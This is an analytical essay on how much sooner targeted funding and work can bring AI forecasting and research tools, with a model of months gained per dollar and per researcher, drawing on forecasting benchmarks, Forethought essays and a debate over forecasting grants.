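# How much sooner can targeted effort bring AI forecasting and reasoning tools?

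## What is being estimated, and how a lead is turned into months

Epistemic AI means AI systems that help people find out what is true or likely. It includes fact-checkers, programs that forecast wars and elections, and assistants that read the scientific literature. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, also counts tools for philosophy. Forethought's earlier essay *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) separates AI for understanding the world (forecasting, policy, strategy) from AI for building things (coding, biology, robots). Its author suspects, without much confidence, that having the first kind advance ahead of the second would be good, since people with better foresight might avoid accidents with what others build.

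Commercial developers will probably make most of these tools eventually, so a funder who wants them earlier needs to know how much earlier extra money or work can bring them. We estimate that lead in months, which requires a few definitions and one division.

### A forecaster and a research assistant

A forecasting tool usually consists of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day) inside scaffolding, which is software that makes the model search, split up the task, run several times and combine the results. The blogger Scott Alexander tried one for a July 2026 essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Alexander asked a system from the startup FutureSearch how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes the system had started three subagents, which are copies of the model that work on separate tasks, and had read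 16 websites. After five minutes it put the chance at 7% and gave its reasons and 212 sources. The run cost $8. A competing tool from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human expert gave 5 to 10%. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, though the two programs may well have read the same web pages.

Other forecasters work similarly. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, Cassi AI's system breaks a question into sub-questions, writes search queries, and discards outdated or irrelevant information. Several models then forecast separately, and another model reads their reasoning and chooses a final number.

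Elicit is a research assistant whose main product helps with systematic reviews, in which researchers try to gather every relevant study on a question and combine the findings. The program collects up to 40,000 papers, screens them against the reviewer's criteria, extracts the data and drafts a report that links each value to the passage it came from. The company reports that its abstract screening keeps 97% of the papers that belong in the review and rejects 93% of those that don't, compared with 98% and 69% for a pair of human reviewers.

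### How good, and how much sooner

All of those figures describe quality, as does the result Elicit reports for its newer Research Agent. On a test of drug-development decisions that Elicit built itself, the agent raised 76.7% of the key considerations, and the general model Claude Opus 5 Max raised 68.8%. A buyer can use that comparison, but it doesn't show a funder whether Elicit made such tools available sooner, because a gap of about eight points might equal three weeks of progress in general models or two years of it.

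The default path is the course a capability would take without any special push. Targeted effort is money or work put into bringing that capability forward, beyond what the market would spend on it. Time gained is the number of months between the date the capability arrives with targeted effort and the date it would have arrived on the default path. A superb forecasting tool gains its users only two weeks if an equally good competitor is two weeks behind, while a clumsy fact-checker in a language with few paying customers may gain them five years.

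Forethought expects that how much sooner a tool could arrive depends on how well the market already provides it. It finds it hard to imagine anyone moving an important application forward by decades, since companies tend to build valuable things soon after they become possible. It thinks the most obviously profitable tools might be sped up by only weeks or a few months. For tools that are harder to picture or to sell, it guesses many months or even years. These estimates are judgements and are not based on measurements.

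### Three dates

"Arrives" can mean several things, and much confusion about time gained comes from mixing them up. The feasibility date is the earliest date at which the underlying models are good enough to support the tool. The build date is when somebody produces a good version. The date of use is when the people who need the tool begin to rely on it. An invented example, a tool that helps government ministries forecast crises, shows how far the answers can differ:

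| | Default path | With the effort | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models can support the tool | January 2027 | January 2027 | 0 |
| Someone builds a good version | October 2027 | March 2027 | 7 |
| Ministries use it | January 2029 | September 2028 | 4 |

The developers could truthfully report a gain of seven months. The ministries gained four.

A project devoted to one tool doesn't change the feasibility date, because that date depends on the general progress of models. Scaffolding, the software built around a model, does little when the model is weak. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review by Metaculus of the tournaments on its website, where people and programs compete at forecasting, found that scaffolding began to explain differences between the bots' results only once nearly all their makers had switched to frontier models. That may partly reflect makers learning which model to pick.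 But *FutureEval Spring Results*, on a later Metaculus tournament, also describes a clear shift since the autumn of 2025 in how well models use their scaffolding, as one would expect when a feasibility date passes.

Effort can move the build date because much of the work can start early. Forethought suggests assembling data and scaffolding in advance, so that the tool is ready almost as soon as the models are. But work can also start too early. Forethought's 2024 essay raised the concern that the models of the time might not be good enough to be really helpful, or might need a lot of laborious patching that would be useless for later models.

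The date of use can be years later than the build date. Human forecasters had methods that worked, such as putting probabilities on the questions behind a decision and keeping score, but few institutions adopted them. One guess, from the same essay, is that the methods don't help enough for an outsider who uses them to beat an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change their habits slowly. The author expects AI to have an easier time because people already measure its performance in numbers. Alexander is less hopeful, and his own behavior is some evidence for his view. He asked two AI forecasters about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement had funded, and they gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that the question was probably outside what such systems are good at, and carried on. He may be right about that, but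 if an enthusiast sets aside the first unwelcome answer, a minister probably will too. Work on trust and habits inside institutions could then gain more months of use than better software would.

### Scoring a forecast

A lead has to be measured before it can be converted into months. Forecasting accuracy is usually measured with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

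Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a ceasefire will last through June and a 30% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If the ceasefire lasts and the bank leaves rates alone, the squared errors are (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and (0 − 0.3)² = 0.09. The Brier score is their average, 0.065. If the bank cuts rates instead, the second squared error is 0.49 and the score is 0.265, slightly worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything.

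A score of this kind means little by itself, since a forecaster who predicts sunrises will have a nearly perfect one. Alexander points out that one can really only compare forecasters with each other, and then include some group whose ability people already have a feel for. The usual choice is superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. The idea goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about almost everything, and began to wonder what the word "expert" meant. He later helped found the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for a forecasting programme run by a US intelligence research agency and picked out those with the best records.

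ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, scores superforecasters and AI models on the same scale. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024), which introduced it, describes a stream of new questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions each answered. A perfect score is 0, and always guessing 50% scores 0.25. Superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from 0.25 to 0, and the best model 60%.

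By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could no longer statistically distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human score comes from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. The company has an interest in the matter, but the point is fair, and the institute lists the same caveat. Live contests suggest that the 2024 score is not badly misleading. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question on that site's own scale, a margin that could easily be due to chance.

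### From points to months

Let D be the number of points that an effort adds on some measure, and g the number of points by which the default path rises each month. Then

time gained = D ÷ g.

If ordinary models score 40 today and improve by 1 point a month, and a specialised tool scores 46, the ordinary models will need six months to catch up, so the tool's users have a six-month lead. Metaculus reasoned this way when it estimated that good scaffolding was worth around nine months of model progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* applies the same reasoning to the gap between machines and people, equating a gap of 0.017 Brier points with about a year of progress.

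The division is trivial, and it is only as good as three assumptions.

Dividing D by g assumes that the default path rises at a steady, known rate. Bastani and colleagues estimate that the best models improve by 0.016 Brier points a year overall. The rate is 0.020 on questions that a computer generates from data series. On questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, it is 0.015 when models can see the market's price and 0.036 when they cannot. A lead of 0.02 points would be worth 16 months at the slowest of these rates and less than seven at the fastest. The quotient is meaningful only if D and g come from the same kind of question. Even then, g can vary widely. On Metaculus, the bot team trailed the professionals by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and only 1.25 in the spring of 2026. Anyone calculating a rate from that series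 in mid-2025 would have concluded that the bots were getting worse. Much of the movement is probably noise, but noise in g matters because dividing by a number close to zero produces an enormous, spurious gain.

The formula also needs a measure that tracks usefulness. Bastani and colleagues found several models copying the market prices that came with the questions. GPT-4.5 returned the exact price on 26 of 122 questions and stayed very close to it on most others, which earned a good score but added no information. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 ForecastBench entrants had done worse than the price supplied to them, and that none had beaten it after allowing for the number of entrants. A system can still be useful if it doesn't beat the market. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one that was less accurate than the market on a set of heavily traded questions, but averaging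 its forecasts with the market's gave better forecasts than the market alone. Policy-makers also often want conditional forecasts (if we pass this law, what happens to crime?). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in tests about a year earlier, so months gained on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones.

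Finally, the formula assumes that D, the lead measured on one day, stays constant, so that the tool is always six points above the ordinary models. The lead shrinks if the next model does by itself what the scaffolding used to do, an effect called washout. Forethought's 2024 essay predicts that much of the work that boosts these abilities in the short run will not matter after a couple of years.

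### The path nobody sees

Even with a perfect measure, nobody can observe when a tool would have arrived if the team that built it had not done so. Alexander describes a setting where such comparisons are possible. The Forecasting Research Institute is using the strategy game Freeciv to test whether AI systems can forecast the effects of a single decision, because a researcher can load an old save, change exactly one thing and play on. Nobody can replay the AI industry's history this way, so people who estimate time gained rely on substitutes for the missing date.

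The simplest method is to extend the trend of past progress and see when it would have reached the tool's level, but such projections are imprecise. When Bastani and colleagues projected that models would match superforecasters in November 2026, their 95% interval ran from December 2025 to January 2028. A gain of three or four months would be too small to detect within that range. Past progress also includes whatever earlier targeted efforts added, so the trend may already be steeper than progress would be without such efforts.

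Another option is to compare the capability with a similar one that got no special push, and measure how much later that one came. This may overstate the effect of the push, because funders tend to choose promising fields, which might have moved faster anyway.

Comparison with a baseline system gives a cleaner measurement. In its tournaments, Metaculus enters plain bots that give a model one simple prompt and little other help. The gap between these and more elaborate bots measures what the extra scaffolding adds, but not how much any one team contributed. If twenty other people would have built much the same scaffolding that season, it may be months ahead of the plain model even though each team's own contribution is close to nothing.

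That leaves the lag of followers, the time until somebody else catches up. In November 2026 Alexander put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialised forecasters. This lag may differ from the time the startups gained, because the followers were watching them and may have changed course in response. Six months is too low if the followers learned from the startups and so arrived sooner than they would have done alone. If they instead delayed work on forecasting because the startups were already providing it, a form of crowding out, the estimate is too high.

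## The argument that these tools can be brought forward, and the argument that the gains wash out

Most of the case for bringing these tools forward comes from three essays that Forethought published between August 2024 and April 2026. Over that time, its writers changed their view of what holds the tools back, largely because AI models improved.

### How the proposal developed

In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden set two conditions for durable work. More computing power shouldn't solve the problem by default, and industry shouldn't already have strong reasons to put a lot of effort into it. The first condition comes from what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, which is that general methods using ever more computation have tended to beat methods built on human expertise. A hand-written procedure for estimating how often coups succeed would probably fail this test, because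 later models will work without it. The second condition rules out making AI agents better at long tasks, since AI companies will do that anyway and with far more money.

One project that Finnveden thought would pass is getting AI systems to write large numbers of forecasting questions and look up the answers after the events. Such a system improves with progress, because cheaper computing lets it produce more training data. Another is a set of experiments on which arguments lead people towards the truth and which mislead them. Those experiments are hard to postpone because human participants already know how past events turned out, whereas researchers may later be able to test a model on those events by training it only on old text. Finnveden thought that automating highly structured literature reviews, which is roughly what Elicit sells, was too narrow to help much with strategy.

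In March 2025 Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose guesses of weeks to years were mentioned earlier, put more weight on timing, arguing that even a small gain could change the order in which capabilities arrive. Suppose that AI able to help somebody design a dangerous virus would arrive in June 2028, and a system that screens DNA orders for such viruses would arrive in August. Bringing the screening system forward by three months would put it first. Based on this argument, Forethought suggested that around 30% of the people working on existential risk should make such tools a focus straight away, which is a large shift to recommend on the basis of guesses about months.

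Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden write in Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* that the main obstacle two years earlier was that models were too weak. By April 2026 they were fairly confident that people could build several very useful applications with existing models and simply hadn't. They expect this obstacle to fade too, because once AI systems do most of the research and programming, anyone with enough computing power will be able to build a strong tool quickly. The remaining limits would then be computing power, whether people trust and use the tools, and whether anyone can check that the answers are good. Forecasts can be checked against events, but there is no comparable test of whether a philosophical clarification has clarified anything or merely feels satisfying. Human judges can fill in, but they become relatively expensive as machines take over the rest of the work.

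If they are right, the gap between the feasibility date and the build date will nearly disappear for anyone who can pay for the computing. A funder would then gain only a few months by writing software early, and would do better to work on computing budgets, methods of checking, or getting the tools used sooner.

### Four reasons for doubt

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) sets out the main objections and replies to them. It also considers whether such work might speed up AI in general, and expects this effect to be very small for tools far from core AI research. In its replies, Forethought accepts that very strong and long-lasting boosts will be hard to achieve, but argues that a boost is still worth having if it comes at a crucial time or lasts reasonably long.

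**The market fills the best openings.** A funder looking for useful tools that nobody has built is competing with thousands of founders. In a podcast conversation about the March 2025 essay, Vaintrob replied that there are still too few founders, since models can often do a job months before anyone offers a usable product, and the people who run startup incubators keep asking for more AI companies. That was a fair description of early 2025. But Vaintrob also recalled that AI companies made up 80 or 90% of a recent class at the incubator Y Combinator, and at that rate founders may soon fill the openings that remain.

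Forethought's other reply is to choose tools that the market has little reason to supply. The most concrete list of these is in *Request for Proposals*, a call for AI forecasting and reasoning tools from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder formerly named Open Philanthropy. The funder expects AI companies to stop their models from inventing court cases and academic papers, because customers notice, but not to remove subtler errors and biases that don't hurt sales. Companies even have an incentive to let models flatter users, who are often more satisfied with a model that mildly agrees with them. Forethought's reply seems convincing for a tool that tells customers they are wrong, but less so for ordinary forecasting, where several startups already compete.

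**Investors withdraw when others pay.** Suppose a fact-checking company would have raised $2 million from private investors, and a foundation gives it $3 million instead. If the investors then put their money into something else, the company is only $1 million better off, and the other $2 million of the grant has in effect funded whatever the investors bought. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust. That figure is only illustrative, but if it is roughly right, the objection is much weaker for short projects, because a grant that brings a tool forward by four months does so before investors react. The objection applies much more to steady support for an established company, and hardly at all to a tool that no investor wanted to fund.

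**Later automation makes the work easy to repeat.** Vaintrob compares some present work to digging a hole when a big excavator is on its way. The hole will be ready a little sooner, but the time might have gone into building the next excavator. Forethought accepts that waiting will sometimes be sensible, but favors work that automation speeds up least, such as work that needs human participants or experiments on living things. The 2026 essay gives two examples: collecting human judgments about what wise decisions look like, and recording researchers' internal discussions so that a later model can learn from them. Recording a year of meetings takes a year, however good the software becomes. For ordinary programming, by contrast, the objection gets stronger each time the models improve, and the main remaining reply is that somebody may need the tool before the better automation arrives.

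**New models make the work obsolete.** Forethought's own example is machine translation, where deep learning replaced earlier generations of tools. Vaintrob's main reply is that a temporary boost can still be valuable. A specialised tool that is useful only between the releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6 may help with a problem that comes up in those months. When models improve quickly, even a month's lead in a tool for negotiating treaties could make a large difference to what the tool can do. Vaintrob also recalled research by Epoch, which studies trends in AI, showing that improvements made after a model's main training could be worth as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training computation. That is evidence that the boost can be large, but it doesn't show how long the boost lasts, which is what the objection is about.

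Vaintrob also replies that early gains may compound. A better forecasting tool might produce data sooner or speed up research on forecasting, and so bring forward even the system that replaces it. This could be true, but nobody at Forethought has estimated the size of the effect, and the next general model could plausibly be built without any help from the small tool it replaces.

Ozzie Gooen's experience bears on several of these doubts. In 2019 he founded QURI, a small non-profit that created Squiggle and maintained Guesstimate, two programs for estimating uncertain quantities. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, Gooen announces that after about seven years QURI will stop developing new software, and that he is leaving for a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind. He had felt constrained by the cost of computing, which is consistent with the 2026 essay. He also doubted that Squiggle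 still offered a large company enough, now that language models were so much more powerful. Gooen thought the niche was too small to attract much business, so competitors had not displaced QURI. That made it the kind of neglected work that Forethought recommends, but it also meant that QURI depended on donors, and two of the funders interested in the area had closed fairly quickly. Some of the gains have lasted, since researchers still use Guesstimate and Squiggle.

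### Which kinds of effort should last

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt propose four ways to bring these tools forward: data and tests, scaffolding, the allocation of computing power, and the removal of obstacles to adoption. The doubts above apply much more strongly to some of these than to others.

Data and tests are most likely to last, because they don't depend on the details of any one model. A collection of documented mistakes in decision-making could train next year's model as well as this year's. A test that a computer can score gives developers a target and lets a system learn quickly from its own attempts, as the Go-playing program AlphaGo did by playing against itself. Forethought suggests that a prize for better tests may sometimes achieve more than collecting data directly.

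Some of this work also has to start early. To find out which methods suit long-range forecasting, researchers would like a capable model trained only on text written before a certain date, so that they can test it on later events whose outcomes they already know. One way to get such models is to train on text in chronological order, which a company has to commit to before an expensive training run begins. Sorting the text by date is difficult because news sites update old articles, and the updates may reveal what happened later. Finnveden mentions one team that dealt with this by letting its forecasting program read only a few websites with reliable dates, which excluded most of the web. In 2024 he recommended working on the problem, and in April 2026 he and Cotton-Barratt still recommended models with strict cut-off dates. The market had either not supplied them by then or not supplied them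 well enough, which mildly supports the claim that this kind of work is neglected.

Scaffolding is quick to build but soon loses its value. Forethought acknowledges that the next generation of models may make a given improvement obsolete, and justifies the work by what the tool does in the meantime. Finnveden adds that the people who built the tool keep their skills and can improve later models faster, which is probably true but would apply to almost any project.

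Allocating computing power means persuading those who control it, mainly AI companies and governments, to use some of it for these tools. The argument for this is that it will matter more once AI systems do the research, because the choice of which research gets the chips will then largely decide which tools arrive first. Finnveden wants AI companies to have their own teams for forecasting and similar work, because outside groups may eventually be unable to compete. But a company's managers can drop such a commitment whenever they want, and none of the essays explains what would hold them to it.

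The obstacles to adoption include poor interfaces, missing privacy protections and distrust. Institutions change slowly even if the models improve quickly, so progress here is hard for others to repeat in a short time. People also tend to adopt tools they trust and to trust tools that others have adopted, so an early version can shape what people rely on for years, which is a danger if that version is bad. Finnveden adds that there is reason to begin before the tools are very good, because people may support a new method while they assume it will confirm what they believe, and turn against it after it has contradicted them. Vaintrob thinks slow institutions are one of the things people will most wish they had started on earlier.

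### Persuading others to build

Everything so far concerns what Finnveden calls direct strategies, in which the funder's own project improves the tools or the habits around them. An indirect strategy aims to get others to invest by showing, through a demonstration, a test or an argument, that powerful tools are coming. For example, a small group might publish a program that forecasts fairly well, hoping that a large AI company or a government will start a serious programme of its own.

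On this route, it matters less if the method fails to carry over to the next model, or if larger organisations later push the small group aside, because the demonstration will already have attracted builders. Vaintrob suggests other ways to attract them, such as holding a conference or promising to pay whoever gets enough people to use a fact-checker.

Finnveden himself was only somewhat in favour. He wasn't sure that a demonstration in one field would change anyone's mind, since people may judge what is coming by how clever the latest model seems overall. There is at least one report of success, from an interested party. The head of the Forecasting Research Institute says that its public test, ForecastBench, attracted interest among senior US national security officials because it showed AI catching up with the best human forecasters. The details are confidential, so outsiders can't tell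 whether the interest led to anything.

The indirect route also makes the time gained harder to measure. If a small group's demonstration leads a large company to build the same tool a year earlier than it otherwise would have, the small group's lead also disappears a year earlier. This looks like washout on a chart, even though users have gained a year. Telling the two apart requires knowing why the large company started.

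### The dispute over funding

Coefficient Giving had planned to spend $8–10 million on the proposals it received by February 2026. Later that month it announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, although Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds. Its staff had given a reason for doubt in the call for proposals, where they said they thought general models might match superforecasters before 2030 without special tuning.

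Soon after the closure, a forecaster who had once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold published *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. He was writing for the effective altruism movement, which tries to give money where it does the most good and which, by his count, had put nearly $100 million into forecasting. Charities that distribute malaria nets can point to about 200,000 lives saved, but he could find almost no decision that had demonstrably gone better because of a forecast. He compared forecasting to blockchain, a tool whose admirers look for problems it might solve. He also thought the market would have paid for the platforms anyway, since the betting sites Kalshi and Polymarket have each raised billions of dollars. He thought the grants continued because forecasting is fun and has become part of the movement's culture.

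The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied in *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*. He concedes that the impact of forecasting research has been far from what he hoped, and that experts and superforecasters have often underestimated AI progress. But he says the institute has informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US officials, mostly in ways he can't disclose. His clearest public example is a forecasting tournament whose participants predicted that AI models would soon reach the top scores on most existing tests. That result helped persuade Coefficient Giving to ask for better tests. The tournament did influence a real decision, but Coefficient Giving also commissions research from the institute.

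The two sides disagree less than it seems about what the market would supply. Marcus is probably right that betting sites need no charitable funding to take bets on sport and bitcoin. But the chief executive points out that such sites are poor at forecasting distant or unlikely events and at answering the questions policy-makers find most useful, such as how much a given safeguard would reduce a risk. So the market may have covered some kinds of question and left others almost untouched, as we would expect from Forethought's argument about neglected tools.

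In the comments on the post, several people who work on forecasting partly agreed with Marcus. A member of the Swift Centre, which sells forecasts to organisations, corrected his claim that it had received millions in grants, but thought donors had spent too much on platforms and research and almost nothing on helping institutions use forecasts. A researcher at the charity Founders Pledge doubted that more precision was worth pursuing, since he knew of no important institution that would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one. He thought forecasting was useful because it forces organisations into habits such as asking clear questions and discussing disagreements openly. *Why forecasting fails decision makers* is more pessimistic. Its author has seen organisations champion forecasting but ignore it in their own grants and plans.

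If that is the real difficulty, better AI forecasters may arrive early and sit unused. The chief executive is more hopeful, because AI may soon make good forecasts over 100 times cheaper. But for officials who rarely consult forecasts, price probably wasn't the main obstacle, so a lower price may not help much. He also says decision-makers have told the institute that they want forecasts that take their confidential documents into account, and an AI system could read those without passing them to a crowd of outside forecasters.

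A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post granted that people with a tool in search of a problem almost never find one, but argued that half-finished technology can cut years off the solution when the right problem comes along. Another commenter suggested asking whether the donors' money had meaningfully increased the good that prediction markets do. Neither Marcus nor the institute estimated that, and without an estimate, the $100 million spent isn't evidence of how much sooner anything arrived.

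### What past cases can test

Many of these claims are about how builders, investors and users behave, so earlier attempts to bring a capability forward can provide evidence for or against them.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models can support a tool months before anyone offers it | A team builds the tool from a model that had been available for months | Teams tried earlier and failed until a better model came out |
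| Investors take a year or two to respond to a grant | Private money stays in for a year or more | Private backers drop out at once |
| New models soon make scaffolding obsolete | A plain new model matches older, elaborate systems | Elaborate systems keep their lead after switching to the new model |
| Data and tests outlast scaffolding | Builders still use them several models later | Builders soon need new ones |
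| Demonstrations draw in larger investors | A large company changes its plans after seeing one | The company had already begun |

The evidence in the last row will usually be hardest to get because companies rarely publish the plans they had before a rival surprised them.

Past cases cannot test other parts of the argument. Whether a few months could put a protective capability ahead of a dangerous one depends on when each arrives, and both dates are still in the future. The argument also predicts that automated research will leave trust and checking as the main limits, but builders of earlier tools never faced those conditions. Past cases can show how large a lead people gained and how long they kept it, at the pace of progress of their time.

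## Models of time gained per dollar and per researcher

Forethought discusses crowding out and washout but doesn't estimate the cost of each month gained. A simple model can show what that cost depends on. The inputs below are round numbers for illustration, though research on other fields gives some idea of which values are reasonable.

### Adding researchers to a field

Suppose L researchers need T more months to finish a tool, and a funder pays for X more to join them. Doubling the number of researchers rarely doubles the speed of progress, because some of them repeat each other's work. So we can model the speed as proportional to L^k, with k between 0 and 1. If k is 0.5, doubling the speed takes four times as many researchers.

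Let c be the share of the new people offset by crowding out, as others who would have worked on the tool go elsewhere. The field grows to L + (1 − c)X, and

time gained = T × [1 − (L / (L + (1 − c)X))^k].

This example assumes that 24 months of work remain, that half of ten new researchers are crowded out, and that k = 0.5. A field of 100 researchers would grow to 105, work about 2.5% faster and finish 0.6 months early. A field of 10 would grow to 15, work 22% faster and finish 4.4 months early.

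At $300,000 per researcher-year, ten people cost $6 million over two years, so each month gained costs about $10 million in the large field and $1.4 million in the small one. If the funder stops paying once the tool is finished, the total in the small field falls to $4.9 million, or $1.1 million per month gained. The table uses the full two-year budget and changes one input at a time.

| Change | Months gained, field of 10 | Cost per month | Months gained, field of 100 | Cost per month |
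|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | $1.4m | 0.6 | $10m |
| k = 0.25 | 2.3 | $2.6m | 0.3 | $21m |
| k = 0.75 | 6.3 | $1.0m | 0.9 | $7m |
| Nobody crowded out | 7.0 | $0.9m | 1.1 | $5m |
| 90% crowded out | 1.1 | $5.4m | 0.1 | $50m |
| 20 new researchers | 7.0 | $1.7m | 1.1 | $11m |
| 48 months of work left, with four years' pay | 8.8 | $1.4m | 1.2 | $10m |

The size of the field matters a great deal. When the new team is small compared with the field, the cost of a month is close to

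annual cost of a researcher × L ÷ (12 × k × (1 − c)),

so a field ten times as large makes each month about ten times as expensive. Halving k doubles the price. Crowding out does modest damage until it is nearly complete, but going from 90% to 95% doubles the price again. The amount of work left doesn't affect the price at all, because a longer project costs more and gains more in the same proportion.

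### Who counts as part of the field

To use the formula, a funder has to decide whether L is 10 or 100, which is difficult. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes the same problem in computer chess, where one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone who works on game-playing programs.

For an AI forecaster, a narrow count of the people working on it would include only the staff of startups such as FutureSearch and Preseen. A broad count would add the researchers at large AI companies whose general models improve every AI forecaster. If the broad count is 1,000, adding ten people brings the forecaster less than two days sooner, at a cost of about $100 million per month gained.

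The right count of researchers depends on what is holding the tool back. If a forecaster needs a stronger underlying model, its arrival depends on the big AI companies, and ten people with a grant will barely change the date. If it needs a good set of past questions, or an interface that civil servants will tolerate, its arrival depends on a much smaller group.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, co-author of two of the Forethought essays, had earlier worked out a similar model in dollars at the Future of Humanity Institute. If the world would be spending R a year on a problem by the time the problem is solved, an extra dollar today brings the solution forward by 1/R years. A field of 100 researchers at $300,000 each spends $30 million a year, so $6 million should gain a fifth of a year, or 2.4 months. The model above gives a quarter of that because it halves the gain for duplicated work and halves it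 again for crowding out.

His version also shows that R is the spending in the year the problem gets solved, which may be far more than current spending in a growing field. Suppose a field spends $3 million a year now but will spend $12 million in the year it solves the problem. An extra $1 million would bring the solution forward by one month, but a funder who looked only at the current budget would expect four months.

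### What economists know about k

The assumption that speed rises with L^k comes from a law that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that researchers have since applied to technologies from computer chips to medicine. In the notation of Erdil and colleagues, it is

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of the technology, I is the research input and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the technology improves. λ, which is k in the formula above, describes how much faster progress goes when more people work at the same time.

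β drops out of the calculation. If the number of researchers stays constant, the law implies that the time needed to get from one level of technology to another is proportional to 1/L^λ, whatever β is. Increasing difficulty makes T longer, but a larger team still saves the same fraction of it.

This is a problem because many published estimates for software are of a different number, r, which equals λ divided by β. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research ever done on it doubles. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, collect several estimates by the research group Epoch AI. The central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimates for other software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles.

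Substituting r for k would be a serious mistake. A k of 1.4 would mean that doubling the staff more than doubles the speed. An r of 1.25 is compatible with both k = 1 and β = 0.8, and k = 0.4 and β = 0.32. In the field of 10, the first pair gives a gain of 8 months and the second gives 3.6 months.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the second pair for software, but its next calculation sets the same λ to 0.14, which would cut the gain to 1.3 months. This inconsistency suggests that little is known about the number. Diminishing returns in general are better supported. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier estimates, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research input at a given time, so a k well below 1 seems reasonable.

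Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their data are poor. They report that often no measure of research input fits the record significantly better than assuming that input makes no difference. Progress may come in jumps, or the counts of research input may miss something important, so this result doesn't show that researchers are useless. Stockfish, an open-source chess engine they studied, improved gradually for years and then jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

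The counts can leave out computing power. Eth and Davidson raise the possibility that much past progress in AI software came from having more chips for experiments, and would have slowed without them. If so, a funder who hires people without buying them computing time will gain less than the formula predicts. They add that work on scaffolding and prompts generally needs little computing, so the problem is probably smaller for a forecasting tool than for a new general model.

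### What it costs to get the people

The $300,000 figure assumes that suitable people will come for an ordinary salary. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) tested a similar assumption by looking at how scientists responded to US National Institutes of Health grants for research on particular topics. Moving them even slightly away from their usual subjects was expensive.

An earlier draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a small shift requires a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. Dinerstein (2019), in *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, illustrates the size of such a shift with a vaccine researcher who switches to a different virus but keeps the same laboratory animal and methods.

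Money had much less influence than familiarity on whether scientists applied for grants. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists whose past work best matched a call had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Dinerstein reports that many researchers returned to their earlier work when the grants ended.

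A funder therefore has to weigh the cost of recruits against how much they add. People who already build forecasting tools are cheap to recruit, but many of them would have done the work anyway, so c is high. Outsiders cost more to attract but add more to the field. If outsiders cost $1.3 million a year each and crowd out nobody, ten of them would gain the small field 7 months for $26 million, or $3.7 million per month gained. Ten insiders at $300,000 a year each, nine of whom would have been there anyway, would cost $5.4 million per month gained, so the outsiders are the better buy even though each costs more than four times as much.

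These prices come from biomedical laboratories with equipment and animals, and programmers can probably change direction for less. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which might outweigh the extra expense.

The quality of researchers may matter more than their number. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or less administration, and inferred from the answers how productive the professors believed themselves to be. By this measure, even within narrow fields, a researcher at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as one at the 10th.

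Professors may be poor judges of themselves, and Bertolotti and colleagues treat this spread as a plausible upper bound. But even a far smaller difference would change the estimated time gained. If ten hires did the work of twenty average researchers, the small field would gain 7 months instead of 4.4 for the same $6 million.

### When nobody knows how much work is left

So far T has been a known number, but a team building a tool to settle philosophical disputes, for example, can't know whether it needs two years or twenty. Cotton-Barratt calls these problems of unknown difficulty and contrasts them with giving every child a laptop, which would be hard but whose cost we could estimate fairly well.

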